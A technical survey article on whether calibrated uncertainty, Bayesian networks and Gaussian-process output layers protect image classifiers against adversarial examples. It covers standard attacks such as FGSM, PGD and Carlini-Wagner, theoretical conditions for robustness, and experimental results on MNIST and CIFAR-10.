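# Whether calibrated uncertainty or probabilistic output layers defend against adversarial examples

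## Adversarial examples, output layers and what uncertainty means

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within a small, stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The best-known case, published in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), is a photograph of a panda with a faint pattern of noise added. A person still sees a panda, but the image classifier labels it a gibbon with high confidence. The paper also reports that one network misclassified 89.4% of attacked images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers. A network that reported its uncertainty better might resist such attacks, or at least flag the inputs. Researchers have pursued that idea since at least 2017, usually by changing how a network turns its internal features into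 probabilities.

### How an attacker finds an adversarial example

Take a classifier with weights $\theta$, an input $x$ with correct label $y$, and a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that grows as the model puts less probability on the correct label. The attacker may add any perturbation $\delta$ whose size stays within the perturbation budget $\epsilon$, and searches for

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y).$$

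The permitted inputs form a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $x$, whose shape depends on the norm. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, $L_2$ is Euclidean distance, and $L_0$ counts the changed pixels. The same radius allows very different changes under different norms. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an $L_\infty$ radius of 0.1 lets the attacker shift every pixel by a tenth of the full range. An $L_2$ radius of 0.1, spread evenly over the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, allows less than 0.004 per pixel.

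The cheapest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeps only the signs, and takes one full-sized step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

Such a crude step works because many tiny changes add up. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, it shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$. For 784 pixels, $m = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the shift is 7.84, although no pixel changes by more than 0.1. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way.

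Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller size $\alpha$, and after each one moves the result back to the nearest point inside the ball:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right),$$

where $\Pi$ stands for that projection. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses bunched closely together. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would do much better.

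Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the problem round. Instead of fixing the budget, their attack looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the model output a chosen wrong class $t$. Its $L_2$ version minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \ne t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\, -\kappa\right),$$

where the $Z_i$ are the logits, the raw class scores before the network converts them to probabilities. The constant $c$ trades distance against success, and a binary search finds a small value that still fools the model. The other constant, $\kappa$, bears directly on defences that rely on uncertainty. At $\kappa = 0$ the attack is content with a bare misclassification near the decision boundary. A larger $\kappa$ rewards it for pushing the wrong class's logit further above the rest, so the attacker can order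 a confident mistake.

All of these attacks can fail on a model that is not in fact robust. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack, is therefore only an upper bound, and a better attack may lower it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the usual loss function. Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks that need no tuning by hand:

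- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, on the usual cross-entropy loss;
- the same algorithm on a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits;
- FAB, a white-box attack that searches for a minimal perturbation;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and queries the model up to 5,000 times per input.

An input counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein offered the suite as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

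### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its weights and gradients. A transfer attack needs much less access to the target model, because the attacker computes adversarial examples on one model and uses them against another. This often works because examples built to fool one model can also fool others (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*). Transfer attacks are normally weaker, though. Mądry and colleagues' network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, kept 64% accuracy against transfer attacks and 46% against the strongest white-box attacks.

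*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of that defence and limited only by the threat model. Access to a model's weights doesn't by itself make an attack adaptive, because an attacker who has all of them can still run an off-the-shelf attack that the defence happens to break.

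The usual way to break one by accident is gradient masking, in which the model gives the attacker useless gradients while the adversarial examples remain where they were. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) makes the point that a failed search does not shrink the space of harmful perturbations. The output layer alone can cause such a failure. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient at $x$ is

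$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\nabla_x Z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla_x Z_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of class $i$. If $p_y$ is almost 1, every coefficient is almost 0, and computer arithmetic rounds the gradient to exactly zero. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant has this effect without altering a single decision. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model in roughly this condition, and merely dividing its logits by a constant made PGD effective again.

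A new output layer can raise measured robustness just by rescaling scores, so such a gain is not trustworthy until someone has tested the layer with an attack designed for it. Even that test may miss a weakness. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences whose evaluations had already tried adaptive attacks, and concluded that designing such attacks cannot be automated.

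### Feature extractor and head

A neural classifier consists of a feature extractor $h$, which turns the input $x$ into a feature vector $h(x)$, and a head $g$, which turns that vector into class probabilities. Most of the proposals discussed here replace $g$ and leave the design of $h$ mostly unchanged.

**The softmax head.** The ordinary head computes one logit per class as a weighted sum of the features, $Z_k = \beta_k^\top h(x)$, and converts the logits into probabilities:

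$$p_k = \frac{e^{Z_k}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j}}.$$

The model's confidence is the largest $p_k$. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* that this confidence depends on how far the features lie from the decision boundary, not on how far they lie from the training data. If there are two classes and their logits differ by 2, the confidence is 0.88. Doubling the length of the feature vector doubles the difference and raises the confidence to 0.98, even if no training example produced features of that length.

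**The Bayesian linear head.** This head keeps the weighted sum but replaces the single weight vector with a probability distribution over weight vectors. For two classes, the Laplace approximation uses a Gaussian centred on the trained weights $\hat\beta$, with covariance $\Sigma$ given by

$$\Sigma^{-1} = \lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)\,h_i h_i^\top.$$

Here $h_i$ is the feature vector of training example $i$, $p_i$ is the trained model's probability for it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the prior. The logit for a new input has mean $\hat\beta^\top h(x)$ and variance $h(x)^\top \Sigma\, h(x)$. The variance is large where the features point in a direction that the training data hardly covered. Averaging over the logit's distribution pulls the probability towards one half but never past it, because the Gaussian is symmetric about its mean. So with two classes and the same trained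 weights, this head gives the same answers as the ordinary one and changes only the confidence. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, also point out that the method treats the features as certain, so it ignores whatever the extractor has failed to learn.

**The Gaussian-process head.** A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and it predicts from similarity to training points. A common measure of similarity is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, $k(h, h') = \exp(-\|h - h'\|^2/2)$, which equals 1 for identical feature vectors and falls to 0 as they separate. Let $K$ hold the similarities among all $N$ training points, let $k_*$ hold those between the new point and each training point, and let $\mathbf{y}$ hold the training targets, with noise variance $\sigma^2$. For numerical targets and a prior mean of zero,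 the prediction at a new feature vector $h_*$ has

$$\text{mean} = k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad \text{variance} = k(h_*, h_*) - k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_*.$$

A single training point with target 1 and no noise shows the behaviour. At that point the mean is 1 and the variance is 0. At distance 1 the mean is 0.61 and the variance is 0.63. At distance 3 the mean is 0.01 and the variance is almost 1, which is about what they were before the process had any data.

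Classification needs one such function per class and a further step that turns their values into probabilities. Exact formulas are no longer available, but the class probabilities still drift towards uniform far from the training features. The computation needed to invert $K$ grows with the cube of $N$, so practical versions use approximations. In *Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness*, Bradshaw, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017) trained hybrids of this kind and summarised the data with a smaller set of representative points. Liu and colleagues used random cosine functions of the features, which reduces the process to a Bayesian linear head on transformed features.

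"Far" in all this means far in feature space. If the extractor maps a strange input onto familiar features, a Gaussian-process head will be confident about it. Liu and colleagues therefore also constrain the extractor, so that for any two inputs

$$L_1\, d(x, x') \le \|h(x) - h(x')\| \le L_2\, d(x, x').$$

The lower bound keeps different inputs from collapsing onto the same features. The upper bound limits how far a small perturbation can move the features, but it can be loose. The theorem covers a stack of residual blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input. If each correction multiplies distances by at most 0.5, the upper bound for ten blocks is $L_2 = 1.5^{10}$, or about 58.

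Unlike a probabilistic head, a Bayesian neural network places a distribution over all the weights, including those of the feature extractor. Its prediction is the average over networks drawn from that distribution, so a white-box attacker has to target the average. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) use the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss. They note that averaging the gradients of the individual networks' losses usually makes a weaker attack.

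### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its actual rate of correct answers. In the example of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, if a model makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. The standard measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence and takes a weighted average of the gaps:

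$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\right|.$$

Suppose a model classifies 100 test images, and its confidences fall into three bins:

| Confidence bin | Images | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 20 | 0.55 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 30 | 0.70 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 50 | 0.94 | 43 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

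The ECE is 0.08, and the model is overconfident in every bin. If an attacker perturbs the 50 images in the top bin so that the model misclassifies them all at the same confidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy on those images is 0.94. The ECE on the original test set is still 0.08, because calibration is an average over a data distribution and the attacker does not draw inputs from that distribution.

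A low ECE can also be nearly uninformative. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes a two-class problem in which 60% of the examples belong to one class. A model that ignores its input and always predicts that class with 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that binning also hides some errors, because opposite errors within one bin can cancel.

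Temperature scaling, the most common fix for poor calibration, divides all the logits by one number chosen on held-out data. Guo and colleagues found it surprisingly effective. It does not change the order of the classes, so the model has exactly the same adversarial examples as before. Calibration can therefore contribute to a defence only through how someone uses the confidence scores.

### Data noise and epistemic uncertainty

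Predictive entropy measures how spread out the class probabilities are: $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, in bits. For a model that averages over weights $w$, the entropy of the average splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H\left(\mathbb{E}_w[p(y|x,w)]\right)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\left[H(p(y|x,w))\right]}_{\text{data noise}} + \underbrace{I(y; w)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The last term, the mutual information between label and weights, measures how much the sampled networks' predictions differ. Suppose there are two networks and two classes. If both networks assign 50% to each class, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it data noise, because each network's own prediction is ambiguous. If one assigns 100% to the first class and the other assigns 100% to the second, the average prediction is still 50–50 and the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic. If both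 assign 100% to the same wrong class, every term is zero. An ordinary softmax network has a single set of weights, so its epistemic term is zero for every input.

The split is less clean than it looks in the equation. Gillis and Trappenberg call it a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as noise under one model and as ignorance under another. They also report criticism that mutual information can understate how much the networks disagree when each one's own prediction is spread out.

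### Refusing to answer, and training against the attack

In selective prediction, the model answers when such an uncertainty score is at most a threshold $\tau$ and refuses otherwise. A low threshold gives fewer but more reliable answers, so Feng and colleagues judge a method by its accuracy over a range of thresholds. An attacker who wants a wrong answer must now also keep the uncertainty at or below $\tau$. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the system can raise the uncertainty of ordinary inputs above $\tau$ so that the model refuses them.

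Adversarial training leaves the head alone and changes the objective. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack from the start of this section, which in practice is approximated with a few steps of PGD. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed inputs. Every update requires a new attack, so the method takes a lot of compute, but the updates change all the weights, including the feature extractor's.

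Researchers disagree about how uncertainty can help against adversarial examples. Bradshaw and colleagues argue that uncertainty is itself a defense, because an output layer that becomes less certain away from its training data will either still classify the input correctly or report high uncertainty. Others argue that the problem lies in the features, and that once a perturbation has given an input the features of another class, no output layer can detect the difference. A third group thinks uncertainty helps only when combined with adversarial training, which makes the features harder to change.

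## The case that a model aware of its own ignorance resists attack

The argument for uncertainty as a defence assumes that attacks move images away from the training data. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, but photographs make up a tiny part of all the possible combinations. Researchers usually picture them as a thin, curved surface, called the data manifold, inside a much larger space. According to the off-data hypothesis, an attacker's perturbation pushes an image off this surface, into a region with no training examples. An ordinary network may still give a confident answer there. An ideal Bayesian model averages over all the networks that fit the training data. Off the surface, there are no examples to make those networks agree, so the model's answer should be uncertain.

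### Networks that are confident only near what they know

Goodfellow and colleagues reported an example of this behaviour in 2014. They tested a shallow radial-basis network, in which the score for a class falls off exponentially with squared distance from a learned centre. Under FGSM with a budget of 0.25, it misclassified 55.4% of MNIST digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean images. The class scores need not add up to 1, so all of them can be low. When several models were given 10,000 images of random noise, an ordinary network assigned more than 50% to some digit in 98.35% of cases, while the radial-basis network never did.

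Goodfellow and colleagues called radial-basis networks "naturally immune", but only in the sense that they have low confidence when fooled. More than half of the networks' answers under attack were still wrong, and FGSM isn't designed to keep confidence high. The networks also generalise poorly, because each unit responds only near one point. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper versions, every model that resisted attack had a high error on its training data. *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (2018) put radial-basis units in the last layer of a deep network and added a threshold for rejecting inputs. It reports resistance to several attacks with a small loss of accuracy.

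Two other results from 2014 count against looser versions of the hypothesis, that modeling the data or averaging a handful of networks is enough to resist attack. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a generative model, which learns what digits look like as well as how to label them, and it misclassified 97.5% of the attacked images. An ensemble that averaged twelve separately trained networks misclassified 91.1%.

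### Gal and Smith's two conditions

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, prove that an idealised model has no adversarial examples under certain conditions, but they define the term more narrowly than usual. A perturbed image counts only if the model is highly confident both before and after the change and its two answers differ. Nonsense images far from the data also count if the model labels them with high confidence. A wrong answer at 60% confidence doesn't count, so at best the theorem guarantees that the model signals uncertainty when it is wrong.

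The first condition is an ideal architecture. The model must fit every training example with probability 1, and its architecture must make it invariant to every transformation that leaves the label unchanged. For example, if shifting a digit never changes which digit it is, the model must treat all shifted copies alike. Training on one example then has the same effect as training on all its transformed copies, of which there may be infinitely many.

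The second condition is that epistemic uncertainty exceeds a fixed level everywhere except in small balls around the training examples and their copies. Suppose there are two classes, no training example is ambiguous, and "high confidence" means a probability above $1-a$, with $a = 0.1$ for instance. The proof then takes three steps:

1. The model's output changes continuously with its input. Since it is exactly 1 at a training example of the first class, there is some ball around that example in which it stays above $1-a$. The same goes for the second class, with an output below $a$.
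2. Outside all the balls, the mutual information between label and weights exceeds $H(a)$, the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $a$. Predictive entropy is never smaller than mutual information, so it exceeds $H(a)$ too. For $a = 0.1$ that is 0.47 bits, which forces the output to lie between 0.1 and 0.9.
3. Every possible input is therefore either inside a ball, where the model gives the label of the training example at its centre, or outside, where the model is not confident of anything.

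The proof depends mostly on the second condition, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Gal and Smith acknowledge that theirs is not an existence proof, and that in some architectures uncertainty rises too slowly or not at all. The proof also puts no lower limit on the size of the balls. If a ball is smaller than the perturbation budget, an attacker may be able to push the image out of it and make the model refuse, but can't cause a confident mistake.

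### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

The first condition is meant to stop the model from refusing nearly everything. An artificial problem from *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) shows most clearly why it matters. The data lie on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, and the model has to tell which sphere a point belongs to. An ordinary network trained on 50 million points still made confident mistakes when the attacker searched only on the spheres. Those mistakes lie on the data manifold, so the off-data hypothesis cannot hold for every model. *Adversarial Spheres* instead links the vulnerability to the small classification error that remains after training.

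Gal and Smith reply that the network lacked the right invariance. A model that treats all rotations of a point alike needs only one training example from each sphere. They compare several idealised models on this problem, including radial-basis networks and nearest-neighbour classifiers. Four of them show what each condition contributes:

| Idealised model | On the spheres | Away from the spheres |
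|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | can be confidently wrong | can be confidently wrong |
| Ordinary network, rotation-invariant | correct | can be confidently wrong |
| Bayesian network | refuses most valid points | uncertain |
| Bayesian network, rotation-invariant | correct | uncertain |

A useful model can't base its uncertainty on distance from the training data alone. With 1,000 training points in 500 dimensions, a new point on the inner sphere is typically about 1.3 away from its nearest neighbour on that sphere, but only 0.3 away from the other class. The model therefore has to be confident across a distance of 1.3 in some directions and uncertain well within 0.3 in others, and it can only distinguish those directions if it is given information about the symmetry.

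Bekasov and Murray (2018), in *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres*, ran this experiment with 1,000 training points and logistic regression on the squared coordinates, a model simple enough for accurate Bayesian inference. Using this model is comparable to applying Bayesian inference to only the last layer of a network. Their attack had no perturbation budget and searched an entire sphere for the point that maximized the model's probability for the wrong class.

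| Method | Mean probability of the correct class, ordinary points | Highest probability of the wrong class under attack | Same attack, newly sampled models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best fit | 1.000 | 0.999 | – |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.957 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.501 | 0.499 | – |
| Variational inference | 0.991 | 0.606 | 0.516 |
| Monte Carlo sampling | 0.976 | 0.558 | 0.205 |
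| Monte Carlo sampling, symmetric prior | 1.000 | 0.341 | 0.301 |

The single best-fitting model was almost perfect on ordinary points but almost certain of the wrong answer at the worst-case point. Monte Carlo sampling, which draws models from the posterior (the distribution over weights given the data), reduced the worst-case confidence in the wrong answer to 56%, which left the prediction wrong but very unsure. A bootstrap ensemble, whose members each train on a random resample of the data, hardly helped, and points that fooled one such ensemble also fooled another. The Laplace approximation, the method behind the Bayesian linear head described earlier, removed the confidence at the attacked points, but also everywhere else.

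Only the model in the last row is confident on ordinary points and still correct at the worst one. For that model, Bekasov and Murray used a prior under which all 500 weights cluster around a common value, as they must if the boundary is a sphere. The result fits Gal and Smith's theory well, since it required both good uncertainty and the right symmetry. But Bekasov and Murray knew the symmetry in advance, and nobody can write down every transformation that leaves a photograph's content unchanged.

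### Why the average gradient can vanish

Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, took a different route. Their theorem is about the gradient that an attacker follows, not about the model's confidence. It applies to infinitely wide networks with infinite training data, trained to convergence, and averaged over the exact posterior from a flat prior. In that limit, at almost every point $x$ of the data manifold,

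$$\mathbb{E}_{w}\left[\nabla_x L(x, w)\right] = 0,$$

even if each network drawn from the posterior has a large gradient and is easy to attack. The argument runs as follows:

1. In the limit, every sampled network has zero loss on the whole data manifold. Moving along the manifold doesn't change the loss, so the gradient has no component in that direction.
2. Whatever gradient remains must be perpendicular to the manifold, where no training example constrains the network.
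3. Take a network whose perpendicular gradient is $v$. An infinitely wide network can represent almost any function, so there is another set of weights that gives the same outputs on the manifold and has gradient $-v$.
4. Both networks fit the data equally well. Under a flat prior they are equally probable, and in the average $v$ and $-v$ cancel.

Suppose the data lie on the horizontal axis of a plane, and consider a data point in the positive class. Network A gives it the score $4 + 10x_2$ and network B gives it $4 - 10x_2$, where $x_2$ is the height above the axis. On the axis both scores are 4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.98. (Real networks only approach zero loss, so the loss here is small but not zero.) The vertical gradient of the loss is $-0.18$ for A and $+0.18$ for B, so the average gradient is exactly zero. An attacker who knows only A moves the point down by 0.5, which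 fools A by lowering its probability to 0.27. B's probability at the new point is above 0.999, so the average of the two probabilities is 0.63, which still gives the correct class.

Step 4 has a gap. For the gradients to cancel, the networks with gradient $v$ must have the same total probability as those with gradient $-v$, and it doesn't follow from each network having some opposite partner. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, describe the earlier result as a conjecture and prove a version of it through Gaussian processes, to which infinitely wide Bayesian networks converge. The mean prediction of a Gaussian process is a weighted sum of similarities between $x$ and the training points $x_i$. Suppose the similarity depends on a dot product, $k(x, x_i) = g(x^\top x_i)$, and the data lie in a linear subspace.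 For a direction $v$ perpendicular to that subspace, the derivative of each term is

$$v^\top \nabla_x k(x, x_i) = g'(x^\top x_i)\, v^\top x_i = 0,$$

because $v^\top x_i = 0$ for every training point. Each term is flat in the perpendicular direction, and so is their sum. This proof works for any number of training examples, and similar ones cover other common kernels and classification. Its price is the linear subspace. Photographs don't form one, and for curved manifolds Bortolussi and colleagues expect only approximate cancellation. They also point out that the variance of the gradient does not vanish, so the protection exists only in the average.

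### Whether attacked images lie off the data

Gal and Smith tested the off-data hypothesis on images whose probability they could calculate. They trained a generator that turns two numbers into a handwritten 0, 1 or 4, and drew 5,000 images from it. As they altered these images to fool an ordinary classifier, the images' probability under the generator fell steadily, even while they still looked like the originals. This supports the hypothesis, but the result was likely in this setting because the generator's images form a two-dimensional surface in a 784-dimensional pixel space, so nearly any change to the pixels moves an image off it.

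More recent evidence comes from vision-language models, which map images and text into a shared feature space. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the features of clean inputs concentrate along a few directions, an attack increases the expected distance between an image's features and those of a randomly chosen clean example. Detectors built on such distances reliably caught attacked images, including in the paper's adaptive tests. This is encouraging for distance-based output layers, because they also operate in feature space. However, the distance increases only on average, and an attacker can search for exceptions.

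Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how much of the input space a network confidently assigns to a class. They started from random noise, adjusted each image until the network gave the class more than 90% probability, and estimated how many independent directions the resulting images covered. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they covered about 3,060 of 3,072 directions, while natural images of one class covered about 10 or 20, depending on the measure. Ordinary networks are thus confident almost everywhere off the data, which is the problem advocates of uncertainty want to correct. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had confident regions of lower dimension, but even the most robust had regions of much higher dimension than the natural images.

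The same numbers create a problem for the hypothesis. If natural images vary in only 20 or so directions, almost any change moves an image off the manifold, including harmless camera noise, so being off the manifold doesn't distinguish an attack from an ordinary blemish. A model that became uncertain whenever an input left the manifold would reject many photographs that people read easily, unless it was also invariant to harmless noise.

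An attacker can also try to stay close to the data. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) argues that ordinary transfer attacks often fail on other models because they drift off the data manifold towards quirks of the model used to compute them. Its method suppresses the off-manifold part of the perturbation within the same budget, using operations as simple as resizing the image or reducing its bit depth. These operations only approximate a return to the manifold, but they suggest that the distance from the data seen in earlier experiments came partly from how those attacks searched.

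### Whether real posteriors meet the conditions

Both theories assume a posterior that nobody can compute exactly for a neural network. The closest practical method is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which in the long run samples from the true posterior but doesn't scale to large networks. Gal and Smith found that HMC's epistemic uncertainty closely tracked the probability of their generated images, rising as the images became less probable. An attack on the HMC network at a budget of 0.1 changed 14% of labels, compared with 10% for random noise. However, each step of the attack used the gradient of only one newly sampled network.

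Gal and Smith got a different result with dropout, an approximation that needs little compute and switches off random parts of the network at each prediction. Its uncertainty had "holes", regions far from the training data where the model was still confident. They turned these holes into an attack that needs no gradients. The attack lays a grid over the generator's two-number codes, computes the model's uncertainty at each grid point, and picks the confident points farthest from the data. In a small test with 15 images, 76% of the nonsense images made this way received a confidence above 90%. Averaging several dropout models closed some of the holes but not all. Gal and Smith concluded that the main obstacle for practical Bayesian networks was uncertainty that doesn't rise fast enough, rather than a lack of coverage.

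In real networks, the gradient also vanishes only approximately. Bortolussi and colleagues measured it on a problem where the data lie on a line in the plane. In one of their settings, the average perpendicular gradient of a Bayesian network fell from 0.113 with 16 hidden neurons to 0.048 with 512, while that of an ordinary network fell from 0.434 to 0.123. The Bayesian gradients are smaller but not zero, and a small gradient may give no protection. As Carbone and colleagues note, FGSM ignores the gradient's size, so a component of one billionth is as useful to the attacker as a component of 1, provided its sign still carries information.

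### Attacks that get round a vanishing gradient

A larger problem would remain even if the gradient were exactly zero, because the theorem concerns the gradient at points on the data manifold and an adversarial example lies some distance away. If we subtract $100x_2^2$ from both scores in the two-network example, both probabilities on the axis are still 0.98 and the two gradients there still cancel. But at a height of 0.3 the scores are $-2$ and $-8$, and the average probability of the correct class is 0.06. The model is now 94% confident in the wrong answer, at a point that an attacker could not find by following the gradient from the axis. PGD, however, often begins from a random point inside the ball. The average gradient there is generally not zero, and in this example following it takes the attacker further from the axis.

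When the gradient vanishes at an image, there may be no adversarial example nearby, or the gradient may fail to reveal one. Carbone and colleagues' results suggest the second. They compared FGSM and PGD with a perturbation that moved each pixel up or down at random, all with a budget of 0.1. For an HMC network on MNIST, accuracy was 96% under FGSM, 97% under PGD and 85% under random noise, and the noise did the most damage in three of their four comparisons. They took this as confirmation that the gradient had vanished. The results also show that harmful perturbations existed within the budget and that the gradient attacks missed them.

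Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti (2021) followed this up with a genetic algorithm in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks*. The algorithm generates random perturbations inside the ball, keeps those that raise the loss most, combines and mutates them, and repeats. It found adversarial examples for up to 40% of the images on which gradient attacks had failed. They also trained an ordinary network to imitate the Bayesian one and attacked the imitation. Against HMC networks on MNIST, this second attack worked considerably better than PGD on the real model, but less well than the genetic algorithm.

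The results across inference methods partly fit the theory. PGD left HMC networks at about 95% accuracy on MNIST but reduced networks with one of the crudest posterior approximations to about 10%, so a better posterior made the gradient less useful to the attacker. Bortolussi and colleagues report that their Bayesian networks were also more robust than ordinary ones to ZOO, an attack that needs only the model's outputs. But ZOO uses those outputs to estimate the gradient numerically, so it has the same limitation as attacks that compute the gradient directly, and Yuan and colleagues found that it did about as well as PGD against HMC.

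Yuan and colleagues' HMC networks still kept more accuracy under the genetic algorithm than ordinary networks usually keep under gradient attacks. This is weak evidence of robustness because their PGD baseline ran for only five steps and a random search in 784 dimensions can easily miss adversarial examples. Feng and colleagues accept the theorem in the infinite limit, but traced the robustness that Carbone's and Bortolussi's teams had measured in finite networks to errors in the attack code.

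## Gaussian-process output layers: the experiments

Making only the head of a network probabilistic, with a single value for each weight of the feature extractor, takes less computation than a posterior over every weight. Bradshaw and colleagues did this in 2017, citing an argument that the lower layers of an image network mostly detect edges and corners and so gain little from a Bayesian treatment. The claim that a Gaussian-process head protects against adversarial examples originated in their paper.

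### The hybrid network

The hybrid uses a convolutional network to extract features and a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel as its output layer. Each class has a latent function, a random function of the features whose value is that class's score. In the largest CIFAR-10 model, a 40-layer network reduced each image to 25 features, which were the inputs to ten latent functions.

Inverting the full similarity matrix for 55,000 MNIST digits would take on the order of $10^{14}$ operations. Bradshaw and colleagues used inducing points instead, a small set of positions $Z$ in feature space (100 of them on MNIST). The model learns where to put these points and what values the latent functions take there, and inverting a 100-by-100 matrix takes only about a million operations. Training maximises a lower bound on the log probability of the labels:

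$$\log p(Y) \ge \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{q(f_i)}\left[\log p(y_i \mid f_i)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q(f_Z)\,\|\,p(f_Z)\right).$$

Here $f_i$ stands for the latent values at training image $i$, $f_Z$ for those at the inducing points, and $q$ for the approximate posterior. The sum favors latent functions that explain the labels. The KL term penalizes the posterior for moving away from the prior, so it moves only when that improves the fit to the labels enough to offset the penalty.

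A rule called the robustmax then turns latent values into class probabilities. It gives probability $1-\beta$ to the class with the highest latent value and shares the remaining $\beta$ equally among the others. The latent values are themselves uncertain, so let $q_k$ be the probability that class $k$ has the highest one. With $K$ classes, the prediction is

$$p_k = (1-\beta)\,q_k + \frac{\beta}{K-1}\,(1-q_k).$$

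Bradshaw and colleagues usually set $\beta = 0.001$. For features like those of typical 7s, the latent function for 7 is almost certainly the highest, and the model gives that class a probability of about 0.999. Far from all the inducing points, the ten functions have nearly the same distribution, so every $q_k$, and therefore every $p_k$, is close to 0.1. Under this rule, no class ever gets a probability below about 0.00011, so the log likelihood of a single image can't fall below about −9.1.

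Every step is differentiable, including the matrix inversion, so the gradient of the bound reaches the extractor through the head, and the extractor learns features that suit the Gaussian process. Training end to end from scratch worked on the smaller networks but failed on the 40-layer one, which the team had to train with a softmax head for 225 or 300 passes through the data before switching to the Gaussian process.

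The hybrids were about as accurate as ordinary networks on clean images. With a small extractor on MNIST, the hybrid got 99.3% right and the ordinary network 99.0%. With the shallower CIFAR-10 extractor that the team used for its attacks, the hybrid got 77.7% and the ordinary network 76.9%. This improved on the radial-basis networks that Goodfellow and colleagues had tried, which were resistant or accurate but not both.

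### Results under attack

Under FGSM on MNIST, the hybrid's error rose much more slowly with the perturbation budget than the ordinary network's. The hybrid also did better on CIFAR-10, but the attack succeeded against it much more easily there than on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 budgets started at about one brightness level out of 256, and Bradshaw and colleagues called both models "very fragile".

The Carlini-Wagner attack produced the most striking results. The team ran its untargeted $L_2$ version on 1,000 images from each dataset, counting any wrong label as a success.

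| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attacks on the ordinary network | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Failed attacks on the hybrid | 381 of 1,000 | 207 of 1,000 |
| Extra distance needed on the hybrid, successful attacks only | 0.529 | 0.071 |

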